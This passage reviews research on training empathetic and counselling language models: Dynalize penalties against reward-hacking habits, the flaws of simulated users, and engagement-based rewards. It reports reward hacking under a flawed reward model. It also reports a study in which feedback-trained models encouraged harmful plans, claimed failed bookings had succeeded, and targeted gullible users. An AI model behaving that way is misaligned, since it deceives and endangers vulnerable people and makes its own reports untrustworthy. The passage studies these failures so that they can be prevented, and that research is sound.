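The evaluation shows that a reward based on feelings can teach a model to side with people, including those who want the truth. The mix of simulated users is therefore part of the reward, and developers should choose and report it as carefully as the formula. The evaluation covers only single replies, so it doesn't show what happens after a long conversation.

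*AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) proposes penalizing replies whose emotional tone matches the user's too closely. The proposal is only theoretical, and it seems to target the wrong thing. It would penalize a subdued reply to someone in mourning but might not penalize a calm reply that endorses an angry person's false accusation.

### How "Okay" took over

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) present Dynalize, a method for handling a reward that is roughly right but easy to exploit. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to write a counsellor's next reply in recorded conversations. The reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences, so this next-turn training relied on unusually expert judgments.

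Its scores rose throughout the 200 training steps, but the counselling improved and then declined, as measured by MindEval. In this benchmark, an AI judge rates ten-turn conversations with simulated patients.

Baldo and colleagues found that the share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. They counted these replies across 1,000 different conversations, so a grader who read only one would have had no reason to mark it down. Other habits spread in the same way, including asking many questions at once, giving unrequested lessons in psychology, and telling people what they had achieved before they had said so themselves.

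In one conversation, a person worried about their grandfather says all they can do is pray. The model trained on the reward alone starts with "Okay", restates the person's worries, and asks whether they want to carry on or talk about something else. The model trained with Dynalize asks what they are praying about.

Dynalize adds penalties during training:

1. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies with their scores and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour.
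2. It can add one new penalty to a list, as a short description of the habit.
3. A smaller model checks every training reply against the whole list.
4. The program drops a penalty when no reply in its sample triggers it any more.

The reward for reply $y$ to conversation $x$ becomes

$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5 \sum_{j} h_j(x,y)$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score and $h_j$ is 1 if the reply shows habit $j$. A reply with three habits loses 1.5 points.

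| MindEval score, from 1 to 6 | Reward model alone | With Dynalize |
|---|---|---|
| Best point in training | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| Average late in training | 3.39 | 3.84 |
| Natural, unformulaic replies, late in training | 2.52 | 3.66 |

"Okay" also spread under Dynalize until a penalty for it was added. By the end of training, the model trained on the reward alone showed more than four of the 20 listed habits per reply on average, while the model trained with Dynalize showed fewer than two. The language model that proposed the penalties also judged the benchmark, but two other AI judges gave Dynalize a similar or larger lead. No clinicians rated the final conversations.

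Baldo and colleagues then tried multi-turn training. The model wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and the reward model scored each with the earlier replies in view, so it could detect repetition. Without penalties, the reward again rose while the quality of the counselling improved and then fell, and some of the same habits returned, including the stacked questions. Quality stayed high when penalties were used.

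This happened because the reward for the conversation was the average of the four scores, and averaging a flawed score over more replies doesn't remove the flaw. The model also wrote its own history, so two of the three faults of single-turn training were at least partly absent, but the gaming continued. A judge who compared whole conversations might do better, but this experiment didn't include one.

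Retraining the reward model didn't solve the problem either. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 comparisons that favoured replies without the listed habits, but the policy then exploited mostly different habits.

Dynalize can penalise a habit only after the habit appears. Its judge also assesses one reply at a time, so it discourages even the first "Okay", although the harm comes from repetition. A better penalty for keeping the register steady would depend on how often the phrase had already occurred.

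### The people in the simulation

Most of these methods need a language model to play the user, and these simulated users are easier to talk to than real people. *SimulatorArena* (2025) found them overly verbose and polite. In the customer-service dialogues of *TRACER* (2026), users built on Gemini and Doubao models often gave too much information at once, while real customers were terse and gave information gradually. According to *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), AI agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people and up to 77.8% of the time with some simulated users.

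This patience distorts any measure of presence. A simulated user who explains everything leaves little for a good listener to draw out, and one who never loses patience won't object to an evasive reply.

Simulated users also take on the assistant's style. When Luo and Laban grouped the simulated clients' messages by meaning, the groups depended heavily on the responding model. With GPT-4o-mini as the client, conversations by the same persona formed clear groups when GPT-4o-mini also responded (0.60 on a scale from −1 to 1), but hardly any when DeepSeek-V3.2 did (0.10). If the simulated user drifts with the assistant, a grader may mistake the assistant's drift for a suitable response to the user.

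In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters for real people. They trained copies of a small assistant with the same reward but different simulated users. One simulator was an ordinary chat model instructed to act as a user, and another was trained on real users' messages. Then 283 people worked on writing tasks with pairs of assistants for at least five turns and chose the better reply at each turn.

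The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained one, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the more realistic simulator won 58.1%. The two trained assistants had scored almost the same (88.5 and 88.7 out of 100) with the role-playing simulator as the user, but 72.9 and 82.5 with the realistic one, so a test using only the role-playing simulator would have hidden the difference. People chose between single replies, so the study measured which next turn they preferred within a conversation. It didn't cover emotional support.

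Training with a more demanding simulated user can produce a worse model. When Wang and colleagues trained with a harsher user, who accepted fewer suggestions and revealed less, the best score fell from 79.2 to 66.4. The model trained with the milder user did better even when tested with the harsher one (59.6 against 44.7). Wang and colleagues suggest that a very reserved user gives a weak model too little feedback to learn from.

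Training with real people instead of simulated users solves the problem of realism but creates other problems. REFUEL needs two continuations from the same moment, and a real person can't have the same conversation twice without remembering the first. Real people also don't give an emotion score after every reply. Asking for one would interrupt the conversation, and guessing it from the text would reintroduce the judge's errors. Finally, training involves trying out bad replies, which is hard to justify with someone in distress. A reasonable compromise would be to train with simulators that have learned from real conversations, then test the finished model with consenting people.

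### Staying longer is not presence

Whether real people approve of a reply and how long they stay are the easiest things to record, but both are poor measures of presence. People may stay because the conversation helps, because they're lonely, or because they're still correcting a misunderstanding. They may leave because they're disappointed or because they have what they came for. Willingness to return is also ambiguous. Zhan and colleagues found that people were less willing to re-engage when a model repeated its tactics, but a person who depends on a model will also come back.

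*Echo-N1* (2025) describes a companion model whose reward combines a score for empathy with a score for a captivating, human-like style. Such a style may hold people's attention whether or not the conversation helps them.

Training a model on user approval can teach it much worse behavior than flattery. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In one setting, users approved when the model supported their harmful plans, such as taking drugs again, so it learned to encourage them. In another, users disliked hearing that a booking tool had failed, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

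When only 2% of the users in the therapy-like setting rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to identify them from hints that they were gullible or dependent. It targeted them and behaved properly with everyone else. Zhang and colleagues saw similar targeting when their model had access to each user's goal, and lower standards of behaviour with everyone when it didn't. An average satisfaction score could hide either outcome.

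The researchers designed these simulated users to be exploitable, so the results don't show how common such behaviour is in real products. *Position* (2026) connects the problem to reported cases in which a person took a chatbot's reassurance as part of the evidence for a delusion. It argues that training on short-term approval makes models confuse emotional support with agreement.

Training could instead reward a good ending, regardless of the number of turns. In the house-move conversation, the patient assistant wishes the person good night because they have an answer and are about to ring their brother. An assistant trained to keep people talking might ask about their favourite memory of the garden, which sounds caring but delays the call. The model could earn a point if the person has what they came for, or a next step they chose themselves. It could lose a point for opening a new topic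 after a goodbye, or for saying goodbye while the person is still talking.

Length can still affect the reward by accident. If the program divided $D$ and $M$ by the number of replies, a model could halve the penalty for one lapse by making the conversation twice as long, so the illustration uses totals. But totals favor shorter conversations, because each further reply is another chance to lose points. The penalty for an early goodbye is partly meant to offset this.

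Developers could also ask people a day later whether the conversation had helped. This would catch advice that felt good at the time but worked out badly. It could miss cases where the model wrongly cleared someone of blame, because that person may still be pleased the next day. To catch those, developers would need to test the model separately on cases with known answers, like the Reddit posts, including some where the person asks for the truth.
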